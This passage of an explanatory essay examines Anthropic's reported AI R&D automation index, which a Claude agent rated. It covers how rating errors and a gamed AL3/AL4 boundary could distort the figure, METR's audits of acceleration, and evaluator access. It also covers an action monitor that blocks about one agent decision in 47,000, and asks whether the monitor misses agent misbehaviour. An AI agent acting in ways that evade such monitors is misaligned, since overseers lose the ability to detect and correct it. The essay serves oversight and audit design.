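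TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that in July Anthropic sampled 20% of its work each week, and a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, citing the *Washington Post*, says Claude then rated the work and people checked the results. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

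If Claude wrongly moved 10% of lower-level tasks up to AL4 and missed 10% of the tasks that belong there, a true share of 20% would be displayed as 26%. But the same error rates would have produced a displayed share of at least 10% in February, when the index was below 1%. If Anthropic used the same model and rules in both months, such errors are unlikely to explain much of the rise, although they could have become more common because more tasks may now fall near the boundary between AL3 and AL4. If a newer Claude did the rating in August, the change of rater could explain part of the rise.

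The boundary would also be easy to game if decisions depended on the index. Suppose an agreement limited AL4 work to 30%. A researcher could replace one general instruction with five detailed ones, and much the same work would count as AL3. At present, Anthropic may instead have an incentive to report a high figure, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public and a high figure could make its models look more valuable.

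The index may also miss how fast capabilities are growing, which matters most to safety. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this inside Anthropic. In November it estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty, but found that researchers used AI mostly as an assistant. AI can therefore speed up research a lot through work that the index places at AL3, and a limit on AL4 work might do little to slow that research.

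METR acknowledges two weaknesses in its estimate: it relies on tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The choice of models also affected the result. On Anthropic's benchmark index, METR found an acceleration of 1.9 times, compared with the 1.7 times that Anthropic had reported with one of its models, because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Anyone relying on public models alone would have missed this difference.

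Staff opinions are even less reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

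Along with the index, Anthropic published figures on the supervision of its AI agents. A monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Without planted failures, nobody can tell whether the low rate means that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most misbehaviour.

Before the automation index could govern a decision, a reviewer would need at least the following.

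| What the reviewer needs | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The rating instructions, including the rule for borderline cases | How easily a task could move between AL3 and AL4 |
| About 400 randomly chosen tasks with their original records, for people and another developer's model to rate without seeing Claude's ratings | The AL4 share to within about four points, and how often Claude's ratings differ |
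| February's tasks, rated again by August's rater | Whether the work changed or the rater did |
| Computing records and project lists from outside the sampled sources | Work that the sample could not include |
| The weight given to each task | Whether 26% refers to tasks, hours or importance |
| A list of who gains from a higher or lower figure | Which way people are likely to push it |
| The right to publish disagreements | Whether outsiders would hear about a problem |

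### Who should test the measurements

The choice of tester affects both what the tests can find and whether anyone believes them.

| Tester | Main advantage | Main weakness | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The metric's owner | Knows the data and can repair faults quickly | Gains from a good result and chooses what to examine | Daily checks of the measurement chain |
| A separate internal team | Has similar access without owning the metric | Works for the same managers and may share their assumptions | Planted failures, attacks on the scoring |
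| Embedded evaluators | See internal systems and unreleased models | Need the company's goodwill to stay, and may grow close to its staff | New tests after each trigger |
| Outside auditors | Have no stake in the product and can compare companies | See only what the company shows them, often late | Evidence for granting a permission |

METR's work on Anthropic shows how much access matters. Anthropic based the conclusion about automated research in its February 2026 Risk Report partly on a survey of how staff used its models. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, citing problems such as the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. An outsider could find these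 faults without inside access, but could not supply a better estimate.

For its later investigation, METR had access to internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and Infobae writes that it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. Giving a second auditor access to the evidence could reduce this problem without making the evidence public.

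METR does not accept payment for these assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company can still influence an auditor it doesn't pay, because it can decline to invite the auditor back.

Anthropic has also promised to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams. McCandlish said in November that METR's investigation had begun earlier and was separate from this commitment. The embedded evaluators are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics such as the automation index. Monitoring the index could mean only reading the latest figure each month. The pledge, as Anthropic describes it, allows evaluators to test the measurements but does not require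 them to.

Legal requirements can also leave gaps. New York City's bias-audit law, for example, leaves out disability. The public has even less information about the automation of AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that this information comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

A law or pledge that required evaluators to test metrics would have to name the tests. It could require them to plant known failures, rate a random sample again without seeing the company's ratings, and publish recall and the estimated visible share next to the metric's result. It would also have to say who can suspend a metric's authority when the metric fails, or the findings could go unresolved, as TSA's did.
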